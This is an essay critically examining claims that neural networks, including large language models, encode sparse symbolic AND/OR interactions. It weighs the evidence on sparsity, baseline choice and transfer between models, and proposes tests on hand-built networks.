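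Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raise this objection themselves. They concede that the dividends might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output, and reply with four observations that the theorem doesn't guarantee:

- **Few large effects:** only about 20 to 80 dividends per input exceeded 5% of the largest one.
- **Transfer between inputs:** a list of 30 to 100 groups covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions in other inputs of the same class.
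- **Transfer between networks:** between 50% and 95% of one network's strong interactions were also strong in another network trained for the same task. Stronger interactions transferred more often. For groups picked at random, the share was usually below 5%.
- **Consistent direction:** a given interaction usually pushed the output the same way in different inputs. The average share with the more common sign was above 0.8.

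These are real findings about the networks. When Li and Zhang trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs, consistency fell and so did transfer between inputs. The theorem still held for those networks, so the measurements must depend on what a network has learned. In another experiment, networks that could solve the task from colour alone formed few interactions between image patches.

Two of the comparisons are easier to pass than they appear. The first uses groups picked at random from all possible groups. These usually contain about half the features, whereas strong interactions tend to involve only a few. Random groups of the same sizes as the strong interactions would overlap more often. The second uses the share of inputs in which an interaction has its more common sign. This share can't fall below 0.5, and random signs would give an average of 0.75 for an interaction found in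 three inputs.

### The evidence from 2026

In August 2026, the group extended the claim to large language models in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026). They examined image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with up to about 14 billion parameters. For each input, they usually chose ten features and ran the network on all 1,024 masked versions. They also added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one feature in the set is present.

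The average number of strong interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. The 100 strongest interactions alone predicted the masked outputs with an R² of 0.997.

To get a short description, the method selects the interactions with the smallest total size that still match every masked output to within 2% of the average change in output from the fully masked input. With ten features, there are 2,048 possible AND and OR effects but only 1,024 outputs, so many different sets of effects fit equally well. For example, if the output is 1 when x₁ or x₂ or both are present, it can be described by one OR effect or by three AND effects (+1 for each feature and −1 for the pair). A single OR of all ten features can replace 1,023 AND effects. The network's outputs don't show which description the network "uses".

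The same 1,024 masked outputs are used to choose the interactions and to measure R², so R² measures how well a list of interactions compresses the table of outputs. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because the input has no other masked versions. Ten features have 10 main effects and 45 pairs, or 55 terms in total, and the group counts a main effect as an interaction of one feature. Compared with those 55 terms, a list of 10 interactions would be a large simplification. A list of 79 is longer, although it can include interactions among three or more features.

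The results also cover only the chosen features. For images, the researchers divided an early layer into 25 blocks, masked the ten most active and left the rest visible. The values in that layer already combine neighbouring pixels, so these features are not strictly inputs. For language models, the researchers picked words and phrases by hand. An earlier paper on the same method, *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), acknowledges that a faithful explanation in this sense doesn't cover the logic among all the inputs. It also reports a test on 15-token sentences that treated every token as a feature. This avoids selecting features but is feasible only for short inputs.

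### Where the sparsity comes from

Ren and colleagues try to prove that we should expect sparsity. Their theorem assumes that groups above a certain size have no effect, that the network's average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and that confidence doesn't collapse when parts of the input are hidden. They conclude that sparsity comes from the task, not from the network's architecture or weights.

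The first assumption alone forces many dividends to be zero. With ten features and no groups larger than three, at most 175 of the 1,023 dividends can be nonzero. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) also requires, as its first condition, that the network encode no highly complex interactions. Ren and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an effect requiring 100 features at once would be a sign of overfitting, and they found that large groups had almost no effect in three language models.

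Zhang and colleagues replace these assumptions with two criteria. The average output must rise with the number of visible features, and it must rise smoothly. A function can meet both criteria and still have too many large interactions to list briefly. Suppose the output is a tenth of the number of visible features, plus random errors of about 0.1 that average to zero among masked inputs with the same number visible. The averages then rise in even steps. But the dividend of a five-feature group adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so its typical size is about 0.6, much larger than any feature's real effect of 0.1, and no short list could describe the function.

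The proof excludes such cases by using another quantity, which measures how much positive and negative interactions of the same size cancel out. The more they cancel, the higher the upper limit on the number of strong interactions. Zhang and colleagues measured the cancellation rather than deriving it from their criteria, and found it limited in 96.6% of the inputs to language models and 86.9% of those to image classifiers. The conclusion that few interactions are strong therefore depends partly on the proof and partly on measurements of these networks.

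Interaction scores also depend on the baseline used to mask features. Take the product of ten features, all equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, the only nonzero dividend is 1, for the group of all ten. With a baseline of 0.5, all 1,023 non-empty groups have a dividend of 1/1024. The network, input and output are the same in both cases, but only the first description is sparse. Ren and colleagues mention that their group has used sparsity to choose baselines for Shapley values. This can be a reasonable way to get a readable explanation, but the resulting sparsity can't also count as evidence about the network.

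### Transfer between models

Zhang and colleagues give particular weight to transfer across inputs. For a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the strong ones in individual images. For 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. Each input had nine features, which form only 129 groups of up to three, so a list of 100 can include most of these groups.

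They also compared pairs of language models and found that the models shared many interactions, especially those of one or two features. They argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons, because individual neurons don't transfer between models in this way.

But matching outputs are enough to explain the shared interactions, because two networks that give the same outputs on all the masked inputs have the same dividends, whatever their wiring. The comparison also favoured agreement because it used only next tokens to which both language models gave the highest probability. Shared interactions are evidence that the two models respond to the prompt in similar ways, but not that they share internal steps, because the two wirings of x₁x₂ show that networks with different steps can produce the same interactions.

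A test on image classifiers found less transfer. The researchers trained two networks with the same architecture on separate halves of a data set. The networks shared 42.7% of the total strength of positive interactions and 31.6% of that of negative ones. The share was above 70% for single features and about 33% for groups of six. Most of the interaction strength in each network was therefore specific to that network, which is hard to reconcile with a common set of symbols, except for the simplest ones.

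Zhang and colleagues concede some of this themselves. They write that the interactions belong to the whole network and not to particular neurons, that other descriptions are possible, and that their explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Li and Zhang also conclude that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network. With these concessions, the claim is that a short list of ANDs and ORs can often summarize how a network responds when someone hides parts of an input. The evidence supports this claim for inputs with about ten features. The word "encodes" also suggests that the network works by checking these conditions, which none of the measurements test.

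### Networks with known steps

A direct test of interaction scores would use a network whose internal steps are known, such as one built by hand instead of trained. Jumelet and Zuidema call this a "glass box" and cite Hao (2020), who used hand-built LSTMs on formal languages to test attribution scores for single features. A transformer compiled from a short program would also work. Neither Jumelet and Zuidema nor Zhang and colleagues tested interaction scores on such a network or compared the scores with the effects of changing hidden units, so their results don't establish whether the scores reveal the computation inside.

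Building a network by hand would remove the doubt about what it had learned, but an interaction score could still fail to distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. For strings with only one type of bracket, one hand-built network could count the brackets still open, and another could match each closing bracket with its partner. Both would accept exactly the same strings. If they also gave the same outputs on the masked inputs, the score would rank the pairs of brackets identically in both, even though only the second network matches brackets with each other.

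An experimenter could tell the two networks apart by changing the running count, which only the first network keeps. If the first network uses the count, raising it by one halfway through a well-formed string should make the network reject the string, and adding one more closing bracket at the end should make it accept again.
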